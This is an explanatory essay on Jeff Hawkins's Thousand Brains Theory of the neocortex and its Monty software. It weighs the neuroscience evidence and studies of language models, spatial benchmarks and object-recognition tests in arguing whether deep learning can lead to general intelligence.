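# Jeff Hawkins and the Thousand Brains Project on whether deep learning can lead to general intelligence

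## Hawkins, the Thousand Brains Theory and the project built on it

Jeff Hawkins (born 1957) is an American engineer and brain researcher who designed some of the first successful handheld computers and has since worked on a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. The Thousand Brains Project is a small non-profit organisation that is turning this theory into software. Hawkins and his colleagues think that the methods behind today's leading AI systems will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. They argue that machines that work on the principles of the neocortex could achieve AGI, though Hawkins often speaks of "truly intelligent machines" instead.

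The methods they have in mind are called deep learning. A deep-learning system is an artificial neural network, made of many layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. During training, the network produces an output and a program measures its error. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Training repeats these steps over a very large number of examples.

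Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Software splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and a mechanism called attention computes how strongly the tokens bear on one another. A large language model (LLM) is a transformer that engineers first train to predict the next token, and usually train further on human feedback, images or practical tasks. Hawkins objects that such models don't learn by moving and sensing, and don't store what they learn in a spatial structure. Both ideas come from his theory of the brain.

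### From the PalmPilot to Monty

Hawkins began his career in the semiconductor industry. According to the website Dementia Researcher, his interest in brain theory dates back to a 1979 *Scientific American* article by Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In 1992 he founded Palm, where he designed the PalmPilot, a pocket organiser with a stylus, and he later co-founded Handspring, which made the Treo, an early smartphone. He set up the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in 2002. Two years later he published *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee, which described the brain as an organ that constantly predicts what it will sense next. He co-founded Numenta in 2005 to discover how the neocortex works and build machines based on the findings. His second book, *A Thousand Brains* (2021), presented the theory that Numenta's researchers had developed.

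Bill Gates reviewed that book in the year it came out, and in 2024 the Gates Foundation gave Numenta a grant to put the theory into code. The foundation's grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), lists $2,690,496 over 24 months from May 2024. Hawkins told Quach (2024), for the Semafor news article *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, that the foundation had approached the company because it saw limits in current AI and thought systems that learn through movement could help in global health. Quach also reported critics' complaint that grand ideas drive Hawkins more than practical use does.

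In November 2024 Numenta released the software, named Monty after the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, as open-source code. Numenta hoped that Monty would need less energy and data than existing technologies, Nellis reported for Reuters in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model*. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) describe Monty's design in *The Thousand Brains Project* and aim for it to eventually manage any task that the neocortex can. They also call it a complement to deep learning, and would leave tasks such as predicting the structure of a protein to other technologies.

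The project left Numenta in January 2025 and became an independent non-profit. Numenta named Viviane Clay as its executive director, with a team of seven full-time employees. Hawkins became research adviser and sits on the boards of both organisations. The Thousand Brains Project explained that Numenta would apply its neuroscience to improving deep learning, while the non-profit would build a new form of AI.

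The project was still a research effort in 2026. In the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/01* (2026), a video review of the previous year, Clay listed results that included two papers and the first time Monty moved a sensor in the real world. Three months later, the project's progress report *2026/04* (2026) reported 197 sets of changes to Monty's code in one quarter and a working prototype of a link to MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The team was still debugging Monty's models of objects that contain other objects. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay say their proposals for learning such objects have not yet been tested in a computational model.

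### A fingertip and a coffee cup

The theory builds on Mountcastle's idea of the cortical column. In the 1950s, while recording from the touch area of cats' brains, Mountcastle found that neurons lying above and below one another responded to similar stimuli, and he called such a vertical group a column. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that by 1978 he had extended the idea to the whole neocortex. He proposed that every column performs the same computation and that areas differ in what they do because they receive different inputs, so that there is, in his words, "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex".

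Hawkins takes this proposal literally. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he compared the neocortex to a large dinner napkin two or three millimetres thick. It holds perhaps 150,000 columns, each the size of a grain of rice. He puts a column at about a millimetre across, while the 2025 paper gives 300 to 600 micrometres. He supports the proposal by pointing out that parts of the visual cortex take over touch or hearing in blind people.

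Suppose someone with closed eyes explores a coffee cup with one fingertip. A column in the touch area receives signals from a small patch of skin on that finger, so at any moment it can detect only a small feature, such as a curved edge or a stretch of smooth wall, which many other objects also have. But the column also receives a signal about how the finger is moving, and it can use this to keep track of where the finger is on the cup. Learning from sensations that change as the learner moves is called sensorimotor learning.

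A location on the cup is defined relative to a reference frame, a coordinate system that is attached to the cup and turns with it. In this example, height is measured in centimetres from the base, although neurons would not use such units. The finger starts on the rim, at 10 centimetres, and the column links "curved edge" to that location. When the finger slides down 4 centimetres, the column updates its location to 6 centimetres and links "top of the handle" to it. After enough of these steps, the column has a model of the whole cup, made up of features at locations, although it never felt more than a fingertip's worth at once. To recognise the cup later, the column compares the features it senses, and the movements between them, with its stored models.

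Hawkins and colleagues assign these functions to particular layers of the column. Cells in layer 4 represent the feature under the finger, and cells in layer 6 represent its location. Both representations change with every movement. Cells in layer 3 represent the object, and their activity stays the same as long as the finger is on the cup.

Hawkins argues that the brain must track locations because its predictions depend on them. A person who runs a finger around a familiar cup and meets a chip in the rim notices it immediately, so the brain must have expected something smooth at that spot. It could not have formed that expectation without knowing where the finger was in relation to the cup. Hawkins bases his proposed mechanism on grid cells, neurons in a region called the entorhinal cortex that track an animal's position in its surroundings, even in the dark. *A Framework for Intelligence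 and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, which Hawkins and colleagues published in 2019, proposed that similar cells exist throughout the neocortex and track positions on objects. They reasoned that such a complicated mechanism was more likely to have been reused than to have evolved a second time in another form.

The 2025 paper adds a step for objects and sensors that turn. If the cup lies on its side, a movement along the table is a movement up the cup. The brain therefore has to rotate both the felt feature and the movement signal into the cup's own frame. Hawkins and colleagues propose that this happens in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which nearly all sensory signals reach the neocortex. Since each fingertip can turn independently, each column needs its own correction. An object's location and orientation together make up its pose.

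Identifying a cup with one finger is slow. When a whole hand closes around it, many columns receive input at once, each from its own patch of skin, and each forms its own list of candidate objects. A finger on the rim could be touching a cup, a bowl or a drinking glass, while a finger on the handle could be touching a cup, a saucepan or a bucket. Long-range connections between the columns let them settle on the cup, the object that fits all the evidence. Hawkins calls this voting. It also works across the senses, because columns that receive input from the eyes have learned their own models of cups. He uses voting to answer vision researchers who told him that people can recognise a picture flashed too briefly for the eyes to move. He replies that learning the object took movement, but once many columns have models of it, a single glance gives them enough input to vote.

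Most objects have other objects as parts. Someone who knows a logo doesn't have to learn it again when it appears on the cup. According to the 2025 paper, a column in a lower region represents the logo, a column in a higher region with input from the same spot represents the cup, and the two link their locations point by point. In Hawkins's version of the cortical hierarchy, every region models whole objects, and the hierarchy represents how those objects fit together. In the usual account, by contrast, the lowest regions detect edges, later ones detect contours and only the last ones recognise objects. Image-recognition networks resemble the usual account.

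In the last and boldest step of his argument, Hawkins infers that the brain areas that handle language and reasoning also store knowledge in reference frames, because they look much like the areas for touch and sight. Historical events can have positions on a map or a timeline. Mathematical ideas might be locations, and an operation such as a Fourier transform might be a movement from one to another. Clay adds that syntax specifies where words stand relative to each other. Hawkins told The Jim Rutt Show that the group has only parts of an answer to how a concept like democracy would fit.

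### What neuroscientists accept and what they dispute

Much of the starting point is uncontroversial. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020) reports broad consensus that functions such as working memory and face recognition depend on the neocortex. It presents the exact repetition of one circuit as a hypothesis inspired by the observed similarity of wiring. Movement also matters to perception. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), the project's paper on Monty's performance, cites a 1963 experiment in which kittens that could not control their own movement failed to develop normal vision. As far as anatomists know, every part of the neocortex, including the areas that textbooks call sensory, sends signals to movement centres below it.

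The column itself is more disputed. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledged in 2017, in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning*, that assigning any function to columns "remains controversial". Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, set out three problems that have persisted through seven decades of research. First, columns have no visible edges. Responses in the touch area change abruptly about every 500 micrometres, yet stained tissue shows no boundary there. Second, many areas do not respond in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, maps of sound features often occupy some layers and not others. Third, columns vary between and within species. Rats have cells tuned to the angle of an edge but no columns of such cells, and about 30 per cent of the squirrel monkeys examined lacked the bands that separate input from the two eyes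 in other monkeys.

Haueis and Margulies conclude that the column has failed as a candidate for the basic building block of the neocortex, though they do not say that columns are unreal. They describe a possible successor, da Costa and Martin's "canonical microcircuit", which is a typical pattern of connections between cell types that does not require borders.

Some of this evidence concerns bands of cells that prefer the same edge angle or the same eye, whereas Hawkins's columns are groups of cells that share a patch of skin or retina. An animal could have his columns without having these bands. Most of his theory would also survive if the cortex were a repeating circuit without borders, although 150,000 separate learners would then be a simplification. But the anatomy gives no reason to think that the repeated unit, wherever its boundaries lie, learns complete objects.

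Hawkins responds to evidence of regional differences in the cortex by arguing that nature has adjusted a common circuit. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the primary visual cortex of monkeys and humans has extra layers, but that dogs, cats and rats see without them, so they cannot be essential to seeing. He thinks it sensible to understand what all regions share first and account for the adjustments later. That order of work is reasonable, but his claim that the differences are only adjustments is hard to test, because he does not say how large a difference would be too large to count as one.

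The evidence for reference frames is weaker than Hawkins suggested in the interview, where he said that researchers had found equivalents of grid cells everywhere in the cortex they had looked. In the appendix to the 2025 paper, he and his colleagues write that there is "no conclusive evidence" of object-centred reference frames in all columns, or of grid cells in layer 6 that produce them. Several laboratories have recorded grid-like activity in parts of the neocortex. The closest match that Hawkins and colleagues cite is a 2025 experiment by Yu and colleagues, in which activity in people's parietal cortex encoded the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. This is the kind of signal the theory predicts, but the experiment shows it in only one region, and nobody yet knows which layer it comes from.

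The gap is partly technical, because a proper test needs recordings from many cells deep in the cortex of awake animals that are handling familiar objects. The theory does make predictions that could fail. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to an edge according to which object it belongs to. The theory implies that such a cell should keep firing when a familiar object turns, even though the edge now lies at a different angle on the retina. Hawkins's group is less committed to grid cells, because it thinks the neocortex might build reference frames in some other way. Outside the group, *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* (2021) draws on Hawkins's theory and calls the topic unsettled. Monty depends less on the outcome than the neuroscience does, because Clay and colleagues store its object models as explicit graphs in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates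 and say they will depart from biology where engineering works better.

The theory's claim about abstract thought has the weakest support. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Park and colleagues that found a grid-like code when people drew inferences about a social hierarchy. But a grid-like signal in one task is weak evidence that people store mathematics or politics in reference frames. Hawkins's case rests mainly on the similarity of tissue across the neocortex, so it is open to every doubt about whether similar tissue does the same job. The claim about abstract thought matters most for general intelligence, because a machine that understood only physical objects such as cups and staplers would fall far short of it.

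Birds and octopuses weaken the inference that an intelligent machine has to copy the mammalian cortex, though they do not refute Hawkins's account of how that cortex works. New Caledonian crows make tools without a six-layered neocortex. Octopuses learn to open jars, though their ancestors diverged from ours more than 500 million years ago and most of their neurons are in their arms. A defender of Hawkins can reply that birds may run the same computation in differently arranged tissue, since anatomists have described repeating circuits in the forebrains of pigeons and barn owls that resemble those of the neocortex. Octopuses are harder to reconcile with Mountcastle's proposal. But they explore crevices with their arms and plainly learn by moving and sensing, so their example counts much more against the neocortex as the only template for intelligence than against sensorimotor learning.

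## The argument that language models will not reach general intelligence

### How strong the claim is

Hawkins and his colleagues expect deep learning to stay useful, but they expect general intelligence to come from somewhere else. In 2024, Clay and colleagues called their approach complementary to deep learning. The same year, in an essay for Fast Company Middle East, *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain's sensorimotor principles*, Hawkins predicted that brain-based AI would replace deep learning as the field's central technology. "We cannot create truly intelligent AI using deep learning," he wrote. He still expects deep learning to be used for particular tasks, including language, where he thinks a purpose-built system can outperform people much as a calculator does at arithmetic.

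Hawkins doesn't object to language models as products. A thread on the project's forum, *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, reproduces an interview on Numenta's website in which he said he was not against "more limited forms of AI, such as ChatGPT", and that Numenta had found ways to run them more cheaply. The thread ends with the suggestion that he opposes only the idea that making models bigger will be enough to reach AGI. He later went further on The Jim Rutt Show in 2025, where he said that truly intelligent machines would not work on the principles of deep learning. Clay said there that she saw no way for deep networks to learn a task like driving as people do.

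In the essay Hawkins argues that victories at chess or translation reveal little about what a system could ever do. He would rather look at the data that goes in and at how the system represents what it has learned. His reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. General intelligence needs a model of the world that predicts the results of actions.
2. A system can only learn such a model by moving and sensing, and has to store it in reference frames.
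3. Language models don't learn by moving and have no reference frames.
4. More data and bigger computers will not supply what is missing.

### Predicting the results of actions

The least disputed part of the argument is that intelligence requires a predictive model. Even Nicolò Fusi, a machine-learning researcher who thinks language models are already intelligent, holds a similar view. In Microsoft Research's podcast *Will machines ever be intelligent?*, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve objectives in a variety of environments, and said that it depends on finding succinct explanations of complex worlds.

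People disagree more about what counts as an action. Hawkins means physical movement. He says that if someone writes that all dogs have purple fur, a reader can go and look at some dogs, but ChatGPT has only its training text. He adds that we could not learn whether there is life on Mars from a model trained on every scientific paper ever written, because somebody has to go there and find out.

These examples fit a chatbot that answers from its training alone, but in 2026 language models also work as agents. A model can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct its mistake. It acts and gets feedback on whether it was right, without moving a limb or sensor. Hawkins seems to have little reason to exclude this kind of action, since he describes a mathematical operation as a movement from one location to another. The Mars example does not distinguish machines from people, because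 a person could not settle that question by thinking either and would also have to send an instrument.

### Whether every intelligence must learn as brains do

Hawkins looks to the brain because it is the only thing that everyone agrees is intelligent. That is a good reason to study it, but a single example can't show which of its features are necessary for intelligence. Neuroscientists have raised doubts about the theory, but even if it were right about every column in the neocortex, it would explain only how brains become intelligent. Hawkins would still need a separate argument that systems that work differently could not become intelligent.

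Subutai Ahmad, Numenta's chief technology officer, argued similarly for the importance of movement on the Microsoft Research podcast. The host, Doug Burger, had asked him to imagine recording everything a person senses in a day and training 100,000 small transformers on the recording, one for each patch of skin or retina. Ahmad replied that a cortical column also starts movements, and those movements determine what it senses next. Sooner or later, a transformer would produce a movement that differed from the one in the recording. From then on, the recording would be useless to it, and it would need a real or simulated world that responded to its movements.

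Clay also told The Jim Rutt Show that deep learning assumes training examples are independent of one another, so engineers can shuffle them and show them to the network many times. A child's experiences aren't independent, she said, because what the child does now affects what happens next.

Both arguments work against a system that learns only from a fixed collection of text. They are much weaker against reinforcement learning, in which a network acts, receives a score for the outcome and adjusts its weights. Researchers have combined this method with deep networks for more than a decade, and they often deal with Clay's problem by storing the network's experiences and replaying them in shuffled order. AI companies now also use reinforcement learning to train language models on programming and other tasks. Ahmad has therefore given a reason to think that an intelligent system must interact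 with something, but not that it needs a body or a neocortex. Burger said he didn't know whether embodiment mattered.

The case for reference frames has a similar gap. Hawkins's example of the chipped cup makes it plausible that a brain can't predict what a finger will feel without knowing where the finger is. But a network could hold that information in a form that nobody designed and that looks nothing like coordinates.

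Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, shares Hawkins's low opinion of language models but not of deep learning as a whole. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told his audience that such systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language, and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach. For years he has promoted his own alternative, a network that learns to predict how the world will change, which is still a form of deep learning.

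### Maps inside language models

Nobody builds reference frames into an ordinary language model. The transformer's design encodes each token's position in the text, but not the position of a feature on an object, such as the handle on a cup. Hawkins told The Jim Rutt Show that, as far as he knew, no version of deep learning stored knowledge in reference frames, and he described most current AI as "statistical hacking of lots of data". But a network can acquire structure in training that its designers didn't build in, so researchers have to look inside trained models to find out whether they contain reference frames.

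Some early results suggested that transformers and brains might be more alike than their designs imply. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) changed how a transformer represents position, so that each new position code depended on the previous one and on the movement just made. The network then developed units that behaved like grid cells and like place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular spot. The result is striking because Hawkins relies heavily on grid cells, but the researchers supplied the movement signal themselves, and ordinary language models don't have one. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied unmodified models. They used a simple formula, called a probe, to read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from a model's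 internal activity. This showed that a model can hold coordinates after learning from text, but not that it uses them to navigate.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy reported a more direct test in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (October 2026), which examined 11 models with between about 600 million and 70 billion weights. They gave each model two facts, for example that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. They then asked about a relationship the text did not state, such as how Carol is related to Alice. The questions covered 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and networks of biological interactions. The larger models answered most kinds of question reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

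The researchers then recorded a model's internal activity at the name "Eve" in a text about a second family with the same structure, and substituted it for the activity at "Beth" in the first text. After this change, the model treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. It had evidently represented the family's structure separately from the names, so a different person could fill the same position. This is hard to reconcile with the view that language models are merely collections of word statistics.

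Another transplant bears more closely on Hawkins's theory. In that theory, the brain tracks a finger's location on a cup by adding up the finger's movements. If a language model did something similar with a family tree, its activity at "Carol" would reflect the whole chain of relationships that led to her. The researchers took that activity from a text in which Beth was Alice's mother, making Carol Alice's sister, and inserted it into a text in which Beth was Alice's daughter. The models mostly still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. They had stored the link between Beth and Carol, and worked out Carol's relationship to Alice only when asked. Some answers did shift towards the other text, especially with family trees.

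Qin and colleagues found mainly a web of links and little sign of a single coordinate system, so Hawkins could fairly say that this is not a reference frame. But the web does much of what he says reference frames do. It gives knowledge a structure that the model can also apply to things that are new to it. Monty's own object models are also graphs, although each point in them has a position.

Language models have done less well on problems about physical space. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested small models released in 2024 on three kinds of spatial problem. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got 49 per cent of the English questions right when it had to combine statements such as "A is left of B", 28 per cent when it had to work out which way something faced after a series of turns, and 62 per cent when it had to follow a list of moves to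 a final position. Probes of its middle layers recovered between 37 and 40 per cent of the variation in relative positions and coordinates, but none of the variation in orientation. The information about positions and coordinates faded towards the layers that produce the answer.

The failure with orientation is interesting because Hawkins thinks turning objects is so difficult that the brain needs special machinery in the thalamus to do it. However, the researchers made the models answer with a single token. Current models are far larger and can write pages of intermediate reasoning before they answer. The experiment shows what a small network represents in one pass, so it doesn't establish a limit on what language models can learn about space.

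### Exploring rooms, playing games and moving robots

If Hawkins is right, language models should do worst when they have to decide where to look. In *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by placing models in simulated buildings with several rooms. A model could turn, walk to an object or look at what was in front of it, and afterwards answered questions about the layout. In a comparison condition, it instead received a record of somebody else's exploration.

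With images as input, GPT-5.2 scored 57 per cent when it received the record and 46 per cent when it explored the rooms itself. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped only from about 60 to 57 per cent. Simple scripted explorers covered the rooms in about nine steps, while the models took at least 14 and learned no more. After the first exploration, the researchers moved or turned some objects. Models often kept to the old layout even after looking directly at the new one, and this was worse with images than with text.

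This is some of the best evidence for Hawkins's side. People and animals learn the layout of a space better by exploring it than by receiving the same information passively, but these models did worse when they explored. However, the drop for Gemini 3 Pro was small, which is evidence against a fixed barrier, and newer models have since overtaken both.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better on a different test of exploration. In ARC-AGI-3, a system enters unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions and has to work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard testing software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than the median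 human. These environments are much simpler than a kitchen, but they do require a system to learn how an unknown environment responds to its actions, which Hawkins says deep learning is not designed to do.

Some transformers used in robotics now learn from data about movement. Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, fed camera images and sensor readings into a language model so that it could plan a robot's tasks. In 2024, the robotics company Physical Intelligence went further with π0, a transformer that builds on a model trained on images and text and learns to produce motor commands from recorded demonstrations.

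Clay and colleagues object that this approach treats movement as a sub-problem, to be solved by starting from a network trained on internet data. In their design, sensing and movement come first, and every learning module can propose actions. This difference would count against robot transformers only if the transformers' design limited what they could do. Ahmad's argument about recordings suggests one possible limit. A robot that has learned from demonstrations can drift into a situation that no demonstrator recorded, and then it has little to guide it. Engineers can reduce the problem by letting the robot practise and learn from its own mistakes. This makes its training more sensorimotor but doesn't make its network more like a neocortex.

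### Scale and the mathematical results of 2026

In his essay for Fast Company Middle East, Hawkins said that deep-learning models "can't discover new knowledge". He argued that AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, extracts answers that are in some sense already in its training data, which human scientists had gathered by experiment.

Mathematics has since become a hard test of that claim. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, with a computer-checkable version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

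We credit mathematicians for finding proofs even though every theorem is implicit in its axioms. Hawkins might say that the models' proof was likewise implicit in the mathematics they had learned, but that would not be a reason to deny them credit. His claim is stronger for discoveries that need new measurements, though in those cases it also applies to human theorists.

The results are also awkward for the theory because Hawkins thinks that people do mathematics by moving through reference frames. Either deep-learning systems have acquired something equivalent to reference frames, or a system can do original mathematics without them, and in both cases he loses part of his argument. He can't easily put proofs in the same class as a calculator's arithmetic, since he gave mathematics as an example of the conceptual thought that his theory should explain.

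He could give a better reply, that AI's success in mathematics may be little evidence that it can do many of the other things people do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI to keep improving quickly, wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) of a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try a vast number of ideas and learn from the ones that work. Nobody can check so easily whether a business plan is wise or a child is being well looked after.

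That would explain uneven progress without reference frames, and it predicts slow progress on different tasks from the ones Hawkins's account does. It is easy to verify that a robot has put a cup on a shelf, though practising the task is slow and expensive. Writing an essay involves almost no movement, but its quality is hard to verify. If language models kept failing at physical tasks while they improved at judgement and writing, Hawkins's account would look stronger. The opposite pattern would favour Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan.

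The systems of 2026 owe their abilities to reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning and tool use, as well as to size. Hawkins may well have been right that scale alone, in the sense of feeding more text to bigger networks, would not be enough. But developers made these additions within deep learning, which he said could not produce truly intelligent machines.

Observers still disagree about how close current systems are to general intelligence. AGI Society reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "AGI has arrived" after Astra's release, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither defined AGI, and both run companies that profit from the idea. Ahmad told Microsoft Research that a transformer is a savant that lacks the curiosity and constant learning of a three-year-old, though he thinks researchers can close the gap.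 Fusi called the models intelligent "in a jagged way" because they can prove difficult theorems but fail at simple tasks. He suspects that both their architecture and their training need rethinking, so his view is closer to Hawkins's than his description of the models as intelligent suggests.

### The teenager who learns to drive

Jim Rutt, the host of The Jim Rutt Show, says he always silences people who expect larger language models to become AGI with one example. He imagines a 17-year-old with an IQ of 90 who has spent some hours watching other cars from the back seat. After at most two weeks of practice, the teenager can drive without being a menace, and after a thousand hours he is reasonably good. Rutt challenges his opponents to get the same result from an AI system trained on the same amount of data. Clay agreed entirely and said that her one-year-old son can copy an action after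 seeing it once.

The comparison is a little unfair because Rutt counts only the teenager's hours that involved cars, leaving out 17 years of walking, catching balls and judging distances. Even so, few people would expect a current system to succeed under his rules.

But the rules fix the amount of data, so the example can show only that deep learning needs more data, not that it would still fail with more. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on deep networks, have carried paying passengers for years, though their engineers needed far more driving data than any teenager gets.

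Needing more data becomes a real barrier when the data can't be obtained. Hawkins imagines robots that build a habitat on Mars before any people arrive. One has to repair a broken tool without a screwdriver, so it looks for something else with the right shape and tries a nail clipper. It can't wait for engineers on Earth to collect a million examples of that repair. A system that could learn only from enormous data sets would fail there, and would fall short of general intelligence as most people understand it. Today's models can sometimes manage with much less data by applying what they learned in training to a new problem, as Astra did in ARC-AGI-3. Experiments are needed to find out whether they can do so with real tools and materials after only a few attempts.

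## What Monty shows about learning from little data and computation

Monty is the project's attempt to build a system that can learn from only a few examples. In its published tests, it has learned only the shapes of rigid objects. It learned them with little data and very little computation, helped by the working knowledge of three-dimensional space that its programmers had built in.

### How Monty recognises a mug

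In the published experiments, a simulated camera gives Monty a close-up of a small part of an object, recording colour and depth in 64 by 64 pixels. A sensor module, the part of Monty that handles raw input, reduces this patch to a description of the point at its centre. The description includes the point's location relative to the body, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as colour and curvature.

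A learning module, Monty's counterpart of a cortical column, stores these descriptions as points in the object's reference frame. To recognise an object later, Monty must determine which object it is, how it is rotated and which part of it the sensor is on. Monty therefore keeps thousands of hypotheses at once, each combining a possible object, rotation and sensor location with a score for the evidence in its favour.

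Monty takes the surface orientation it has just sensed and calculates, for every stored point, how the object would have to be turned for that point to match. It doesn't have to try rotations from a fixed list, so it can recognise objects at angles it never saw in training. Some surfaces fit several rotations. A patch of a mug's wall, for example, looks the same when the mug is upside down.

When the sensor moves, Monty updates the sensor's place on the object in each hypothesis:

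x(t) = x(t−1) + R⁻¹v

Here x(t−1) and x(t) are the places before and after the movement, in the object's coordinates. The movement v is measured relative to the body, and R is the object's rotation under the hypothesis. R⁻¹ undoes that rotation, which converts the movement into the object's coordinates.

An invented example shows why this helps. A mug is 12 centimetres tall, and its handle joins the wall at two points, 6 and 10 centimetres from the base. In two hypotheses, the sensor is on the wall in line with the handle, 4 centimetres from the base, but the mug is upright in one and upside down in the other. With positions written as (distance sideways, distance from the base), both hypotheses start at (0, 4). The sensor then moves up 2 centimetres, so v = (0, 2).

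- If the mug is upright, R changes nothing. The new place is (0, 4) + (0, 2) = (0, 6), where the handle begins.
- If the mug is upside down, R is a half-turn and R⁻¹v = (0, −2). The new place is (0, 4) + (0, −2) = (0, 2), which is bare wall.

If the sensor now reaches the handle, the evidence for the upright mug rises and the evidence for the upside-down mug falls. A mismatch in surface orientation can lower the evidence for a hypothesis, but a mismatch in colour can't, so an unfamiliar colour never rules an object out. Monty stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a set margin. If that hasn't happened after a maximum number of steps, such as 500, it gives its best guess.

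Joy Bose, an independent researcher, argues in *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) that this method throws information away, because Monty collects the same evidence whether a finger passes from smooth wall to sharp edge or from edge to wall. Bose would replace Monty's lists of features with bursts of simulated nerve impulses, whose order would carry the information. In tests on artificial data, Bose's method always distinguished objects that had the same features in different arrangements, while a method that merely added up features scored 51.2 per cent, no better than chance. But Monty stores where each feature is, so it can already tell such objects apart. And a mug is the same mug whichever way the finger travels, so there is little reason for the direction to affect the answer. Bose has not yet tried the proposal on the household objects the project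 uses.

Several learning modules can speed up recognition by voting. If one module's sensor seems to be on a mug's rim, that module uses the distance to another module's sensor to calculate where on the mug the other sensor should be. The second module gains confidence only if this agrees with one of its own hypotheses. In the project's tests, Monty needed far fewer steps when it had more modules, and its accuracy stayed about the same. But Monty always stopped once any two modules had reached a conclusion, so extra modules would probably have saved some steps even without voting.

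### 77 household objects

Niels Leadholm, Clay, Hawkins and two colleagues reported these tests in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. The tests used simulated versions of 77 objects from the YCB set, a standard collection in robotics research. During training, Monty saw each object from 14 angles, one for each face and corner of a cube, and received the object's correct name and rotation every time.

| Test condition | Objects named correctly | Median rotation error |
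|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Rotations seen in training, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, with noise, all surfaces blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would have produced the right name 1.3 per cent of the time. The last result is impressive because many of the objects have similar shapes, and a person might struggle to tell them apart if they were all the same blue. The rotation errors make Monty look a little better than it is, since the researchers counted them only when Monty had named the object correctly. When Monty classed several rotations as indistinguishable, they measured the error from the one closest to the truth. That is sensible for an object like a bowl, which looks the same as it turns on its base, and they checked that these rotations produced nearly identical shapes.

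Monty can also choose to move next to the spot that would best distinguish between its two leading hypotheses. This added little in these tests. With a sensor that followed the surface like a finger, it raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and reduced the median number of steps from 30 to 28. This sensor already had a built-in rule for following rims and handles, which left little room for improvement.

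The task was narrower than everyday recognition. Monty saw one isolated object at a time, so it never had to pick out a mug on a crowded shelf. It was also tested on the same 77 objects it had learned. Recognising a particular mug from a new angle is easier than recognising an unfamiliar mug as a mug, which children do routinely.

Monty also benefited from its simulator. A team member explained on the project's forum, in the thread *Help with space and poses*, that the software relied on precise three-dimensional data from the simulated environment, although most experiments added noise. In the 2025 paper, that noise shifted each sensed location by a random amount, typically about 2 millimetres. Monty calculates a movement by subtracting one location from the next, so most of these errors cancel out over a series of movements. A real robot has a harder problem, because if it misjudges its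 own movements, the error in its estimated position can grow with every step.

### Monty against vision transformers

The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. To make the comparison fairer, they stopped Monty from moving around the objects. After one view of each object, Monty named about 50 per cent correctly. A vision transformer trained from scratch named about 30 per cent correctly, even after going through the training images 75 times. When it went through them only once, as Monty did, it never did much better than chance. With eight views of each object, Monty reached 88 per cent, but its estimates of each object's rotation were still wrong by 46 degrees on average.

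A third system, a vision transformer already trained on 14 million images, did better. When the researchers trained it further on the household objects, it learned to name them about as quickly as Monty but was worse at judging their rotation. So a deep network can learn new objects from a few views if it has already been trained on a wide range of images.

Monty had no such experience, but its programmers had supplied the rules for rotating objects and tracking movements, and a way to calculate the orientation of a surface from depth. The vision transformers also received depth, but had to learn from pixels how an object's appearance changes as it rotates. Built-in geometry should help most with rotation, where Monty's advantage was clearest. This is good evidence that explicit reference frames can reduce the data a system needs to learn shapes. It is weaker evidence for using the neocortex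 as a model because, as the researchers acknowledge, roboticists have long used similar methods to work out where a robot is on a map.

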